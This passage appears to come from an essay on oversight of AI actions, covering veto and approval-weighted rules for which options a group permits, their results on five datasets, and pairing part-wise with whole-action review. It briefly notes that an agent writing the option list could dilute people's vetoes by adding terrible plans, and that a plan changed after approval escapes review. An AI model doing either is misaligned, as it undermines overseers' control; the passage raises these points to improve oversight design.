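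A single vote between one proposed action and the default can't split votes among many options or produce a cycle in which every option loses to another by majority vote. But it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the proposal. The group may accept a plan that is slightly better than the default when a much better one was available, and a majority can approve a plan that seriously harms a minority.

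### Which actions may a group permit?

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that address these problems by deciding which complete options a group consents to. Each person assigns a value to every option and marks the ones they find acceptable. The rule returns the set of permitted options, which may contain every option or none, and someone chooses from that set later. An option can fail for three reasons.

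The whole action may have too little support. A threshold rule permits an option only if a fixed share of people, such as half, accept it. The rule doesn't account for how badly the option affects those who object.

It may harm a minority too much. Dong and colleagues adapt a veto rule by the economist Hervé Moulin, under which larger groups can block more options. With n people in total, a group of s people can block an option if none of them accepts it and

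the share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it > 1 − s/n

The managers' case has eight possible outcomes. One manager is a third of the group, so to block an outcome alone, that manager must find it unacceptable and prefer at least six of the other seven. All three managers together need only one outcome that they all prefer to it. If losing a tool counts as −3, cancelling all three subscriptions leaves each manager at −1, so together they can block it in favour of the default.

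Finally, the principle of ruling out clearly inferior options excludes every option that somebody finds unacceptable, as long as at least one option is acceptable to everybody. When no option has unanimous support, the proposed rule compares options in pairs, taking into account who accepts each one. It keeps every option that can reach each of the others through a chain in which each option beats or ties the next, so it keeps all the best options when they beat one another in a cycle.

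Suppose the managers accept any outcome at least as good as the default. If losing a tool counts as −3, all three accept only the default. If it counts as −1, they all accept cancelling all three subscriptions, cancelling any two, or cancelling none. Judging whole outcomes therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the managers' separate votes could not. Someone still has to choose well among the outcomes they all accept, because these include the default even when cancelling everything would be better for everyone.

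These protections can conflict or leave gaps. The veto rule alone can permit an option that almost nobody accepts, if the objectors disagree about what would be better. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an *approval-weighted* veto, which replaces s/n in the formula with s divided by the number of people who accept the option. More than half of the people can then always block an option they object to. Small minorities gain little extra power, while larger ones gain more. If everyone else accepts an option, 10 people out of 100 can block about 11% of the options instead of 10%, and 40 people can block 67% instead of 40%.

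### What the five datasets show

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 175 of these cases, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone. The table shows how many cases violated each principle:

| Rule | Permitted an answer that fewer than half accepted | Permitted an answer that the veto rule would block | Permitted a disputed answer although a unanimous one existed |
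|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 of 319 | 50 of 319 | 132–154 of 175 |
| Veto | 52 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 132–154 of 175 |
| Approval-weighted veto | 0 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 132–154 of 175 |
| Exclusion of inferior options | 7 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 0 of 175 |
| Approval-weighted veto, then exclusion | 0 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 0 of 175 |

Most of the zeros follow from the rules' definitions, so the useful finding is the other rules' failure rates on real judgments. In about one case in six, a majority threshold, probably the simplest rule for a developer to use, permitted an answer that should have been open to a veto.

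The other four datasets covered political elections, kidney transplant priorities, decisions by self-driving cars and artificially generated votes. The veto rule permitted an option with less than half the voters' support in all nine election surveys, all 60 kidney cases and all 60 car cases. In 37 of the 60 kidney cases, but in none of the election surveys or car cases, the majority threshold permitted an option that the veto rule would block.

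The kidney and car data are weaker evidence about whole-action judgments because nobody in those datasets judged the complete options. Dong and colleagues calculated each person's values as weighted sums of features, which leaves out the interactions between features that whole-action judgments are supposed to capture.

The veto rule also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose one of three people wants to block the option they like least out of four. They prefer the other three, which make up 75% of the list, more than the two thirds they need. If an agent adds two options they like even less, they prefer only three of the six to the one they wanted to block, so they can no longer veto it. An agent that writes the list could therefore weaken people's vetoes by adding terrible plans. Dong and colleagues also assume that people report their preferences honestly, and leave open how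 well the rules would resist strategic answers.

### Using the parts to find faults and the whole to decide

Another arrangement collects both kinds of judgment. Reviewers examine the parts and record what they find, and then someone decides whether to approve the complete action. That person's approval covers what the parts do together, and if they refuse, the verdicts on the parts help locate the problem.

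The two sets of verdicts are most useful when they disagree. As in the test for dependence, a reviewer who approves every part but refuses the whole has probably found a harmful combination. A reviewer who rejects a part but accepts the whole may think the plan's benefits outweigh that part's drawbacks, or may have overlooked them, so it is worth asking which. Collecting both sets for a ten-part plan takes 11 verdicts from each reviewer instead of 10, though the verdict on the whole may take much longer than the others.

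The book experiment supports using the parts to find the source of an error. Wu and colleagues note that a person who finds a doubtful fact in the final summary can trace it through the earlier summaries to the original text. This works best for isolated facts, and wouldn't reveal which passage caused a summary to miss a theme that the author built up over the whole book.

The final judgment of the whole action can also become a formality, because someone who has just approved ten parts may approve the whole without thinking again. It would help to ask a different person, or to ask for the overall verdict before showing the verdicts on the parts. The final judge also needs a description of the combined consequences, since the list of approved parts may not reveal them.

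A whole-action judgment shouldn't simply overrule specialists. A security engineer may know that one connection exposes a company's passwords, which a manager couldn't tell from a description of the plan. The engineer's objection should at least pause the action until someone has answered it. But if every specialist had a permanent veto, many good plans would fail, as they do when everyone must approve each part.

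In training, the same arrangement would use the overall judgment as the reward and the scores on separate criteria only to check what had changed. In the medical rubric experiment, a single overall score did better than a sum of separate scores. If developers also reward the separate scores, training optimizes the model for them directly, and they become less useful for finding faults.

In a long task, the agent needs approval for its first step before the complete action exists. The reviewer can judge only a plan and a forecast of its results, much as the overseer does in MONA. If the agent later changes the plan, the earlier approval no longer covers what it is doing. The reviewer then needs to judge the new combination, including the steps the agent has already taken and can't undo.
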